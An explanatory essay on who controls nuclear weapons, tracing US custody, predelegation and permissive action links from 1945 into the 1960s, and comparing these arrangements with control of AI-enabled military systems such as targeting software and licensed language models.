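# Who controls nuclear weapons and who controls military AI, from 1945 to 2026

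## What it means to control a weapon

Control of a weapon consists of the arrangements that determine who can build it, who keeps it, who can make it work, who may order its use and who carries out the order. For nuclear weapons, these arrangements go back to 1945, when the United States built the first bombs and dropped two on Japan. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, and nine states now possess them. Military artificial intelligence (AI) is much newer. It includes software that armed forces use to recognise objects in images, recommend targets, steer drones or draft plans. Private companies write much of this software.

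"Control" can mean several things, and a state can have tight control of its weapons in one sense and loose control in another. Comparisons of nuclear weapons with military AI usually start from the simpler contrast that one leader tightly controls nuclear weapons, while companies make military AI and it spreads to anyone who can buy or download it. On that basis, nuclear arms control, the treaties and understandings by which states limit their arsenals, would offer few useful lessons for AI. The contrast is partly right, but it overlooks the different senses of control.

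### Five questions

1. Who develops and makes the weapon?
2. Who has custody of it, that is, physical possession?
3. Who can technically enable it, so that it will work?
4. Who may order its use?
5. Who carries out the order?

The United States divides control of its nuclear weapons among several institutions. The National Nuclear Security Administration, an agency within the Department of Energy, designs, produces and eventually dismantles the warheads, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a US Department of Defense handbook. The Department of Defense has custody for most of a weapon's life. The official definition of custody includes responsibility for a weapon's movement and for access to it, as well as possession. Only the president may order use. The crews of missile silos, submarines and bombers would carry out the order, but they need a code from outside, which they receive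 only after the president has authorised use.

Outsiders most often skip the question of enabling. Specialists use the term "use control" for technical or procedural means of stopping a weapon from working without authorisation. Under the US Department of Energy's *Use Control* definition, the same devices must also allow timely authorised use while "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation. The word "delaying" is accurate, because even the best-known device, the permissive action link, a lock that requires the right code before anyone can arm the weapon, can only delay a determined person who has the weapon in hand.

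Someone can therefore have the ability to use a weapon without the authority, or the reverse. A pilot carrying an unlocked bomb can use it even against orders. A president whose codes cannot reach a submarine still has authority over its weapons but is temporarily unable to use them.

### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver gave the central difficulty its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use and never to go off otherwise, but measures that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. Requiring more approvals for a launch, for example, makes it harder for a rogue officer to fire a weapon, but also harder for a government to respond before incoming missiles land.

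*Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux, 2019), a study of command systems in India, Pakistan and South Africa, divides the dilemma into reliability, safety and security. Reliability fails if an enemy destroys the weapons, or kills the leaders and cuts the communications they would use to direct the weapons. Strategists call an attack on leaders and their communications decapitation. Safety fails if a weapon detonates because of mishandling or poor design. Security fails if the people holding a weapon fire it without permission. An officer might deliberately defy the chain of command, or a field commander about to be overrun might fire to keep the enemy from capturing the weapon.

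Safety is the part of control that engineers can most easily quantify. American design rules require that, in normal conditions, the chance of a nuclear detonation before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. For a credible accident, such as a fire or a plane crash, the limit is one in a million. It is hard to imagine a comparable figure for the risk posed by a frightened officer. To reduce that risk, the Department of Defense relies on screening its personnel and on the two-person rule, which requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon.

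Good switches do not guarantee custody either. In 2007 American airmen mistakenly loaded six nuclear weapons onto a B-52 bomber, flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana and left them unprotected on the runway for about ten hours before anyone noticed. Arceneaux cites the flight as a warning about accidents, but it seems at least as much a failure of custody, because for most of a day the people responsible for the weapons did not know where they were.

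*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) describes a third demand that American policymakers made early on: civilians should control nuclear weapons far more closely than ordinary ones. This demand is distinct from "always" and "never". Predelegation, which gives commanders advance authority to use weapons under stated conditions, can keep a launch both possible and lawful after the capital has been destroyed, but it leaves the decision to a soldier.

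A second pair of terms describes the balance that a state strikes. Negative control is whatever holds a weapon back until the right person releases it: a lock, a missing component, a rule that two officers must act together. Positive control is whatever makes sure that the force can fire when leaders want it to, even under attack. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, reduces much of the design problem to the moment at which a state removes its negative controls and leaves whoever holds the weapons able to use them. (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications: the people, procedures and systems through which a state warns, directs and restrains its nuclear forces.)

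*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) quotes a 1958 memorandum in which the US Air Force's chief of staff set out a "Fail Safe" concept for bombers on alert. The bombers could take off at once, but would not go on to their targets unless they received a specific instruction.

But writers use "positive control" and "negative control" inconsistently, which is partly why Arceneaux prefers other terms. The chief of staff wrote of "positive assurance" that the aircraft would *not* attack, which is negative control in Narang's sense. The Department of Defense also uses "positive control" broadly, for keeping weapons secure at all times as well as for keeping them under command. Narang's sense is clearer and is the one to keep in mind.

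### When leaders hand over the weapon

Older studies by Feaver and the political scientist Scott Sagan divided states into those with assertive control, where leaders keep the ability to use nuclear weapons to themselves, and those with delegative control, where commanders have it. Arceneaux points out that a president cannot personally fire a missile, so any state that wants its weapons to be usable must hand them over at some point. He therefore asks when states do so, and adds a middle type, conditional control. He classifies states by their rules, the locks on their weapons, and where they keep the weapons' parts.

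| | Delegative | Conditional | Assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders hand over the ability to use weapons | In peacetime | Early in a crisis | Late in a crisis |
| Rules | Decentralised | Centralised in peacetime, decentralised in a crisis | Centralised |
| Weapons | Assembled and mounted on missiles or aircraft | Parts separate but close together | Parts separate and dispersed |
| Locks | Few or none | Easy to bypass, if present | Extensive |
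| Main danger | Accident or unauthorised use | Unintended escalation | Decapitation |

Conditional control is a sensible compromise in peacetime, but it causes problems at the start of a crisis. A state may mount warheads on missiles as a precaution, but an enemy who sees this will probably think it is preparing to attack. At the same time, the military gains influence over decisions that civilians had kept to themselves, and everyone is working with poor information. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) classifies Russia and North Korea as having conditional control and China as having assertive control. He regards assertive control as the least dangerous type in a crisis, although a state that adopts it may be unable to answer a first strike.

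Narang suggests that some states would hand over their weapons only in the middle of a war, or perhaps not at all. Apartheid-era South Africa had six bombs and planned, if it was losing, to reveal or test one to draw in American help, which might not have required transferring any to ordinary military units. Narang also identifies two very different kinds of state that could hand over weapons in peacetime, so the label "delegative" is a poor guide to how reckless a system is. One kind trusts its procedures and people so much that it sees little risk; he names the Cold War United States, Britain's missile submarines and probably France. The other has such fragile communications that it is afraid to wait. He doubts that any state is in that position today, though Pakistan may have been, briefly, after its 1998 tests.

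All of these placements rely heavily on inference. States closely guard the details and rarely leave their peacetime posture, so outsiders tend to infer a state's command system from its broader nuclear strategy.

### A commander out of contact

Suppose a colonel commands a battery of nuclear missiles near a border. War breaks out, and on the third day an enemy strike cuts all communication with the capital, so the colonel cannot tell whether the government still exists.

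Under delegative control, the missiles have been ready since before the war, and the colonel needs no further code to fire them. Instructions he received earlier determine whether he is allowed to fire, but nothing physical enforces them. Arceneaux describes such a force as liable to "fail deadly", meaning that operators are likely to default to using their weapons when communication breaks down.

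Under assertive control, the warheads are still in a distant depot, or the colonel has them but lacks the code, so none are fired. An observer can't tell whether the force has failed safe or "failed impotent". It has failed safe if the leaders designed it not to fire in these circumstances, and failed impotent if they wanted retaliation and the broken line prevented it.

Under conditional control, whether the colonel can act depends on whether the order to assemble and disperse the weapons arrived before the strike. If it did, he is as free to act as a colonel under delegative control; otherwise, he is as helpless as one under assertive control. Both governments can foresee this, so the attacker has a reason to cut the communication lines early, and the defender has a reason to hand over the weapons even earlier.

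Each version resembles a real nuclear force. Pakistan's Nasr is a battlefield missile meant for use against advancing Indian troops. Narang expects Pakistan to keep it under central control in peacetime. If India mobilised, he expects Pakistan to mount the warheads and prepare the batteries to move, with few if any physical barriers left on the weapons. The crews would still nominally need an order. British missile submarines carry all the information their crews need to launch. As far as outsiders can judge, China plans to withhold the ability to fire until as late as possible, perhaps until after it has been hit by a nuclear strike.

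### Delegation and diffusion

The colonel's problem arises inside one state. Delegation passes authority or capability down a single state's chain of command, while diffusion spreads a capability among independent owners, such as other states, companies and individuals. People call the result of either one "distributed", which causes much confusion.

The ability to use a weapon can spread down a chain of command without spreading to more governments, and the reverse can also happen. For much of the early Cold War, American bomber crews on airborne alert were physically able to drop the nuclear bombs they carried, but every crew answered to the same president. Now imagine that forty armies have bought the same guided missile, and each requires a general to approve every launch. No junior officer can act alone, but no single government controls the missile.

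Ownership of nuclear weapons is broadly centralised, since the number of states that have them has grown only from one to nine in eight decades. Whether command is also centralised depends on the state and can change from day to day. Narang judges that most nuclear powers keep a low level of readiness in peacetime, and that none delegates the ability to use the weapons as extensively as the United States has.

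The difference between delegation and diffusion matters because they need different remedies. A government can reverse its own delegation by fitting locks, recalling warheads to a depot or rewriting standing orders, and its officers have to comply. Other owners do not take its orders, so to reverse diffusion it has to bargain with them, deny them supplies or threaten them.

Diffusion and delegation may still be linked in practice. Arceneaux argues that a state facing a neighbour with much stronger conventional forces has a reason to delegate control of its nuclear weapons sooner, so that even a limited invasion risks a nuclear reply. If he is right, diffusion to such states would bring more delegation. Three countries are a small sample for a general theory, but the mechanism is plausible.

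### Three kinds of AI-enabled weapon

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that selects or recommends targets, whose performance depends on machine learning. Machine-learning software learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. AI-enabled weapons therefore include both flying bombs and programs used in an office.

The first example is a drone that guides itself to a target. An operator launches it, and image-recognition software steers it over the last stretch, for instance after jamming has cut the radio link. Who trained the software, and who built the airframe? Does a unit that stores crates of these drones have custody in any sense that a nuclear guard would recognise? Can anyone above that unit lock them? Does the launch order specify one drone or a whole class, and who is carrying it out once the link has gone? The drone is in something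 like the colonel's position, except that its designers chose beforehand whether it would fail safe or fail deadly.

Software that recommends targets to staff raises different questions of control, because the weapon that fires may be an ordinary gun. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, mentions the computer vision models in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense effort that began in 2017. Control of such a model depends on who trains and updates it, who holds the servers and the data, and who can switch it off. It also matters whether an officer who approves a list of targets in seconds has really ordered the strike, and whether the crew that fires knows where the target came from. An officer could keep all of the formal authority but exercise very little judgement, because people tend to trust machines too much, especially under time pressure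 and stress. Shanahan warns of this tendency, which is known as automation bias.

A general-purpose language model that a company makes and licenses to a defence ministry is the hardest case to place. Shanahan gives "problem scoping and mission analysis" as examples of military use. By the definition above, the model counts as an AI-enabled weapon only while staff use it to select or recommend targets, so the same installation's status can change within a day. Control also depends on whether the company keeps custody by running the model on its own machines or the ministry holds a copy, whether the company can withdraw access, whether its usage terms (the conditions a supplier sets on how customers may use its model) limit what a commander may order, and who carries out an order that began as generated text. Shanahan worries in particular that such text can pass into wider assessments, and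 from there into nuclear planning, without anyone marking where it came from. The person giving the order might not know that a model had contributed to it.

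## 1945 to 1960: from civilian custody to dispersed weapons

In the late 1940s, control of American nuclear weapons was nearly as centralized as people commonly imagine. The government owned every bomb and a civilian agency kept them, so the air force had to ask that agency to hand one over before it could drop it. By 1960 the armed forces had custody of most of the stockpile, which had grown from about a dozen weapons to more than twelve thousand. The president had also given several commanders written permission to use their weapons if war cut them off from him.

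### The state monopoly

While American diplomats were proposing international ownership of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, Congress was debating who should run it at home. Congress rejected an early bill that would have let serving officers sit on the governing board. It instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the programme to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five full-time civilians. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the AEC took over all the weapons and material from the wartime Manhattan Project and became responsible for developing, making and keeping atomic weapons. The Act gave the armed forces a liaison committee, but it also allowed the president to direct the AEC to deliver weapons to them "for such use as he deems necessary". That provision later became the legal basis for transferring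 almost the whole stockpile to the military.

Secrecy was part of the monopoly. The law created a category of "restricted data" that covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons. Lawyers have read it to mean that such information is secret from the moment it exists until officials declassify it, even if a private person worked it out without government help. Secrecy also kept much of the government uninformed. In April 1947 President Truman was shocked to learn how few bombs he had. The written report left the number blank, and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, told him aloud that there were about 13, none of them assembled. The airmen who would have to drop the bombs knew little about them either. The air force had only six men able to arm a bomb in 1945–46 and no realistic plan for using one, according to a commentator quoted in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and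 Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a study for the Department of Defense.

The Act was clear about who kept the bombs but less clear about who could order their use. In May 1948 Army Secretary Kenneth Royall asked the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior foreign policy and defence officials, to decide whether the United States intended to use atomic weapons in a war and who could authorise their use. According to a book extract in CrimeReads, Royall suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, could perhaps authorise it themselves.

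Under NSC-30, a National Security Council report from September 1948, the armed forces were to plan for atomic war, but the decision to use the weapons belonged to the president. *The President and the Bomb* describes this as possibly the first formal statement of the president's sole authority. The council's staff did not try to settle whether he would ever give the order. They thought it "imprudent either to prescribe or to prohibit beforehand" the use of any weapon, since nobody could predict what kind of war it would be. Wainstein and colleagues call this a "decision not to decide". It meant that the military had to base its war plans on a weapon that it did not hold and might never receive.

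### What the contractors could decide

The AEC kept the wartime system for making bombs. The government owned the materials, plants and laboratories, and it hired companies and universities to run the sites. The University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the weapons. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. From 1949 a subsidiary of Western Electric, the telephone equipment maker, ran the Sandia laboratory, which engineered the parts around the nuclear core.

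These contractors decided a great deal about method, as they hired the scientists, worked out the designs and solved the production problems. They could not decide how many weapons to make, who would get them or what they would be used for. Under principles that Truman approved in September 1952, the Department of Defense stated the numbers and types it wanted, the AEC proposed rates of production, and the president set the programme. Because the contractors owned neither the material nor the factories, they had little basis for attaching conditions to the use of the weapons. When DuPont left Hanford in 1946, the plant and the plutonium stayed behind and General Electric took over.

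Contractors had influence because officials depended on their technical judgement. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, argued in 1948 that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and this became one of the main arguments for keeping them in civilian hands. But the military could also overrule the experts. In the late 1950s the air force wanted a nuclear warhead small enough for the Falcon, an air-to-air missile that Hughes Aircraft had designed for conventional explosives. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) recounts that members of Congress who visited Los Alamos and Sandia in November 1958 heard complaints that the size limits would greatly raise the cost. The complaints apparently had no effect, and the resulting warhead of 1959 was fifteen inches long and weighed fifty pounds.

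### How civilian custody ended

The armed forces began asking for custody in December 1946, before the AEC had started work. They made their fullest case in 1948, as the Soviet Union increased its pressure on Berlin. James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, told Truman that it was dangerous for one organisation to hold the bombs and another to assemble and drop them, because a sudden attack could catch them during the handover. He also argued that crews needed to know the weapon's defects and trust it, and that the military could store bombs closer to where it would need them. Lilienthal replied that the atomic bomb was no ordinary weapon, that its use had the widest political consequences, and that custody could not be separated from the president's own powers.

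Truman sided with Lilienthal in July 1948. He had already told Forrestal that he did not intend "to have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop a bomb. His formal reasons included the close link between custody and weapons research, but by Forrestal's account he also said the coming election had influenced him and they could revisit the matter afterwards. James Webb, the budget director, thought it a "terrible prospect" to give the bombs to services that fought each other and ignored the president's instructions.

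Civilian custody was already limited in practice. By 1950 one permanent storage site had eleven AEC staff and about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons under AEC supervision. This largely undermined Bradbury's argument that soldiers could not do the work.

The design of the early bombs then allowed custody to be given up in parts. The nuclear core, or capsule, was separate from the rest of the bomb, and a crew had to insert it before use. Without a capsule, the large assembly of casing, explosives and electronics could not produce a nuclear explosion. When the Korean War began in June 1950, the Joint Chiefs feared for Western Europe and asked to store these non-nuclear assemblies in Britain. They argued mostly from transport needs, since bombers were moving to overseas bases, cargo aircraft were scarce, and the small capsules could follow by air if war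 came. Truman agreed, and Wainstein and colleagues report that 89 sets were in Britain by the end of July, while the capsules stayed with the AEC in the United States.

On 6 April 1951 Truman went further and authorised the transfer of nine complete bombs, which went to an air force unit on Guam that summer. According to the Department of Defense history, the military argued, essentially as it had in 1948, that the user must have the weapon ready and know how to handle it. Truman made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, his personal representative for custody of the nine bombs. Gordon Dean, Lilienthal's successor, heard of the request and telephoned the White House, where he learned that Truman had already decided. An AEC chronology attached to *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* (1961) records that Dean saw the transfer as the end of civilian responsibility for part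 of the war reserve.

That same spring the Joint Chiefs rejected a proposal to send capsules to match all the assemblies already overseas, calling it "untimely" without giving a reason. By 1953 they wanted the capsules sent, because the assemblies were useless without them and war was expected to disrupt the communications and transport needed to bring the two together. The AEC claimed that an order from the president would reach a storage site in twelve minutes, but Roger Kyes, the deputy secretary of defense, answered that this assumed ideal conditions. On 20 June 1953 President Eisenhower authorised the deployment of capsules to match the assemblies abroad, but only where the United States needed no other country's consent, which at first meant Guam and aircraft carriers.

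Wainstein and colleagues give yearly counts of the weapons in each agency's custody, from which it is easy to work out the military share.

| Year | Held by the AEC | Held by the Department of Defense | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 298 | 0 | 0% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
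| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The jump after 1954 came from a decision to store weapons at operating bases inside the United States as well as overseas. Commanders planned to use most of their allocation in the first few days of a war and doubted that more weapons would reach them in time. The Joint Chiefs added that a scattered stockpile was harder for an enemy to destroy.

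The AEC held out longest over the largest weapons. It opposed the transfer of thermonuclear bombs, and in August 1955 Eisenhower left it with custody of all dispersed weapons above 600 kilotons, roughly forty times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Civilian custodians therefore went to live on military bases, and nobody could insert a capsule into one of these weapons without a custodian's approval and presence, except in an emergency transfer. This frustrated the military. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, complained that a civilian's presence aboard a warship, even with a good cover story, could reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. In June 1956 the AEC agreed to let military officers act as its custodians on ships and aircraft, and in February 1957 Eisenhower extended this to all dispersed sites, leaving the AEC with only formal custody of the weapons there.

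A practice alert in June 1955 showed serious delays in the procedure for handing the AEC's remaining stocks to the military. On 4 April 1956, Eisenhower approved a directive under which all finished weapons in AEC custody would pass to the military automatically in a defence emergency. The heads of the major military commands could declare such an emergency themselves, so the transfer no longer needed a presidential decision when it happened. According to the chronology that Belk forwarded, the AEC made no concerted attempt to defend civilian control after that spring.

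In February 1959 Eisenhower transferred the large dispersed weapons too, after the Joint Chiefs had complained for three years that split custody kept units from being ready. His directive for fiscal years 1960 and 1961 left less than 10 per cent of the national stockpile with the AEC. A revised agreement in 1960 tightened the rules for what remained by requiring an order from the Joint Chiefs or someone above them. Newer "sealed-pit" weapons also made a return to split custody harder, because their nuclear material was built in and there was no capsule for a civilian to keep in a separate building.

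By then some American weapons were also close to leaving American hands. In December 1957 the members of NATO, the Western alliance, agreed to stockpile American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use. American custodians would keep the warheads until release. By early 1960 the alliance's commander in Europe had authorised some allied squadrons to keep two aircraft each on fifteen-minute alert, and rules allowed a few bombs to be on such aircraft while an American stood guard. Senator Clinton Anderson thought that a bomb attached to an allied aircraft was no longer in exclusive American custody. Congressman Chet Holifield was prepared to accept the arrangement while the aircraft was on the ground, but told a hearing in February 1960 that custody ended once "the wheels are up". The Department of Defense disagreed with both of them. It held that American custody lasted as long as taking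 the weapon without authorisation would require force, which meant that a single sentry could be enough to maintain it.

### Advance authority and air defence

None of these transfers gave an officer the right to use a weapon. A policy paper of October 1953 allowed the Joint Chiefs to plan on using nuclear weapons whenever this made military sense, but Eisenhower kept the authority to release them. This did not settle what commanders should do if he was dead or unreachable, or if an attack would be over before he could answer. He responded by giving commanders authority in advance, known as predelegation, starting with air defence, where the time was shortest.

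Fighters and anti-aircraft missiles of the 1950s had trouble hitting fast bombers at high altitude. A nuclear warhead could make up for poor aim, because a near miss would still destroy the aircraft and probably the bomb it carried. In February 1955 a panel of scientists and engineers under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended making nuclear warheads the main armament of American air defence. The panel wanted to engage bombers as soon as radar identified them, far from their targets. It believed there would be no time to telephone the president, so it asked for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads". It also argued that the risk to people below was small, because all the air-defence weapons together would have roughly the explosive power of one strategic bomb.

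Eisenhower signed an authorisation to use nuclear weapons for air defence on 18 April 1956. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) dates his approval of the air-defence instructions to late 1956, but the April date appears on the authorisation itself and is probably safer for the original decision. The air force's first such weapon, the Genie, a rocket carried by fighters, entered service months later, on 1 January 1957. The army's Nike-Hercules missile followed, with many batteries near American cities. By 1961 air-defence weapons made up as much as a fifth of the American nuclear arsenal.

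The public knew about these weapons. In July 1957 five air force officers volunteered to stand beneath a Genie as it exploded 18,000 feet above the Nevada desert, as part of an effort to reassure the public. The advance authority to use the weapons was supposed to be secret, but General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, disclosed it in a magazine interview that September. He said Eisenhower had authorised him to use any weapon at his disposal, "without reference to anybody", against a hostile aircraft in the system. Hardly anyone noticed until the *New York Times* repeated the story a year later.

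The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 exposed the weakness of this arrangement. The Joint Chiefs ordered air defences around Florida to use only conventional weapons against a raid from Cuba. General John Gerhart, the air-defence commander, asked whether the order changed the authority he already held, and pointed out that most Nike-Hercules sites had no conventional warheads. A general in the Joint Chiefs' war room asked whether this was true and was told that it mostly was. Thirty-four sites had two conventional warheads each. The battalion sent to Florida had conventional warheads on all its missiles, so it could follow the order. But in most of the country, commanders who held back their nuclear missiles would have had little else to fire from the ground.

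### The instructions of 1957 to 1960

Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation on 22 May 1957. It covered the defence of American territory and of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. Officials at the State and Defense departments then spent more than two years turning it into instructions for individual commanders, including the heads of Strategic Air Command (the long-range bomber force), European Command and Atlantic Command.

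The rules varied with the danger of starting a general war. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, summarised them for President Johnson, whose updated instructions were basically the same as Eisenhower's. The main provisions of Bundy's summary, published by the National Security Archive, follow.

| Situation | Duty to consult the president | What the commander could attack |
|---|---|---|
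| Bombers or submarines about to strike the United States | None | The attackers, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas |
| Attack on American forces abroad | Every effort to reach him | The hostile forces, but not automatically Soviet territory |
| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | Every effort to reach him | Soviet territory |

A commander had to make every effort to consult "consistent with the preservation of his command", so he did not have to keep trying until an enemy destroyed his forces. The version for Strategic Air Command, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president. That wording could cover a commander who had a working telephone but believed he had no time to use it. Retaliation against an enemy homeland was allowed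 under narrower conditions, only after a nuclear attack on the United States had in fact occurred, approved procedures had confirmed it, and communication with the Joint Chiefs had become impossible. In every case the authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or his successor.

*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists four kinds of attack that could trigger the instructions: a missile launch against the United States from a submarine, an air attack on a "major U.S. force", a "major assault" in an area abroad occupied by major American forces, and a nuclear attack on the United States. The aim was to rule out a nuclear reply to a border skirmish or a stray aircraft. But apart from the mention of missiles, the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional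 attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American troops in West Germany without using nuclear weapons, the head of European Command could have been the first to use them.

Eisenhower accepted this because he expected to use nuclear weapons early in any major war in Europe, but he worked hard on the wording. At a meeting in June 1958 he objected that giving authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he conceded that the need for speed might require more delegation. That December he insisted that the top commanders get his specific approval before passing their authority down, for instance to the general in charge of an army in Germany. In November 1959 he wrote to Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, that the language must not give commanders licence to use the weapons, and told him to meet the commanders in person so that everyone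 understood the instructions the same way. The final text required each commander to make sure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation".

The editing ruled out some reckless readings of the instructions, and the rule against passing authority down kept that authority with a few senior officers. But a commander who had lost contact with Washington still had to judge for himself, probably on bad information, whether an attack was "major" and whether he had time to wait. In January 1961 Bundy warned President Kennedy that, if communications failed, a commander confronted by a major Soviet military move could decide by himself to begin a "thermonuclear holocaust". Two years later Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and said that only the president should decide to launch. Kennedy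 nevertheless left the instructions in force, although he ordered locks for weapons in Europe in a 1962 directive, NSAM 160. In March 1964 McNamara himself recommended that Johnson renew the instructions.

### Was control centralised?

Ownership of American nuclear weapons was largely centralised in the early Cold War. No company or private citizen could lawfully possess a bomb, and the president decided how many to build. Deployment was largely centralised too. Eisenhower personally reviewed and signed each authorisation to disperse weapons, and the numbers were so sensitive that an aide kept them on a separate sheet, keyed to blanks in the text. Custody was centralised before 1951 but clearly was not by the end of the decade. Authority to use the weapons was only partly centralised. Eisenhower gave advance permission to use them if communications failed. He could withdraw it at any time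 while communications worked, but once they failed, restraint would have depended largely on how well a few officers remembered and obeyed their instructions.

The claim is probably appealing partly because of what governments chose to tell the public. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had advance authority. Bundy urged him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record, and the documents were released only from 1998 onward. Until then, anyone who relied on official statements would have believed that only the president could start a nuclear war.

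The United States signed the 1963 test ban treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain while thousands of American weapons were at scattered bases and Eisenhower's instructions were still in force. Evidently, a state could make and keep an arms control agreement with its rivals without its leader controlling every weapon or every decision to use one. It did need to control what its own officers tested and built, and the American government had kept that control throughout.

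## 1961 onwards: locks, codes and different national systems

At the start of the 1960s, Washington worried most about the nuclear weapons it had sent to its allies. Besides the bombs on allied aircraft, the United States was placing Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, where local crews would operate them while an American officer kept one of the launch keys. Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos, toured allied bases in late 1960 with members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. He later recalled that at one base, American custody consisted of a young soldier with a rifle, standing near nuclear-armed aircraft with foreign markings.

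Committee members had already challenged the Defense Department's view that a single sentry was enough. According to OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, a repost of a National Security Archive collection, the committee also doubted that every NATO member should be treated alike and raised the possibility that nuclear weapons would spread within the Soviet bloc.

Some allies seemed riskier than others. In *The secret code is 00000000*, a message to a cryptographers' mailing list, Bellovin (2004) notes that many in Washington thought France politically unstable. France had exploded one of its own bombs in Algeria, nominally as a test, to keep it away from rebellious generals. Less than twenty years after the Second World War, the Soviet Union found the idea of German access to nuclear weapons extremely threatening.

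The Pentagon had its own reason to want locks. It planned to answer a massive armoured invasion of West Germany with short-range nuclear weapons, which had to be near the border to be useful. Units there might be overrun within days, and a desperate junior officer might fire without permission. If the weapons needed a code, the Pentagon could place them closer to the border with less risk of capture or unauthorised use.

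### Kennedy's order of June 1962

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), better known as NSAM 160, contains both President Kennedy's order and the advice behind it. Jerome Wiesner, his science adviser, had reviewed how quickly the government could put locks on the weapons in Europe and what this would cost. Wiesner pointed out that a lock could serve four different purposes, each technically harder than the one before:

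1. stopping a lone, mentally ill individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. making a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought existing safeguards already met the first purpose in part. The fourth could not be met until engineers could make a weapon destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. He thought the available equipment would probably stop a disturbed individual and would at least deter military units from acting on their own. He then gave Kennedy five options.

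| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| 4 | Option 3, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
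| 5 | Option 4, plus American systems in Britain and carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth option. The first three would have put locks only on weapons meant for allies, and allied governments would probably have seen this as a sign of distrust. Kennedy told the secretary of defense to consult the State Department about the political problems of scheduling the work, since some of the weapons were for American forces and others for allied forces.

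Bellovin argues that the locks "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". This fairly describes Congress's original motive, and the order did not cover missile crews in the United States. But it is too strong for Europe, where Kennedy paid extra to lock American weapons and where Wiesner had listed unauthorised use by American forces among the dangers.

The order did not say who should hold the codes. Wiesner noted that commanders could keep them at any level, and that in an emergency a headquarters could release the code to the American custodian beside the weapon. The weapon would then be as ready, and as loosely controlled, as it had been without the lock. This must have reassured officers who feared being left with bombs they could not use. The same hardware could therefore support central control or delegation, depending on where a government kept the codes.

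Work on the locks moved quickly. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a memorandum of March 1963 that gave the project the "highest national priority". The government also wanted the Soviet Union to develop locks, and in December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described them in a public speech, apparently with that hope.

### What a lock can and cannot do

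A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock built into a weapon. At first, engineers planned an electromechanical lock that required a preset number for aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would have a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. For nuclear artillery shells and short-range missiles, the plugs would be kept in safes that destroyed their contents if someone forced them. Later PALs are electronic, and some disable the weapon when they detect tampering.

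The plan included no locks for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for an infantry unit to fire, because the available locks were too big for it. It was also likely to be among the weapons closest to the enemy, and so among the most exposed to capture or to being fired in panic.

In a set of slides, Bellovin (2004) says a permissive action link (PAL) is supposed to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies from using a weapon. He calls allies the original motivation. A PAL cannot stop anyone who legitimately has the code, and it does not affect whether an order is wise or lawful.

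Bellovin also distinguishes PALs from launcher locks, though the press often confuses the two. A launcher lock stops a crew from firing a missile, but if someone removed the warhead, only a PAL would go with it.

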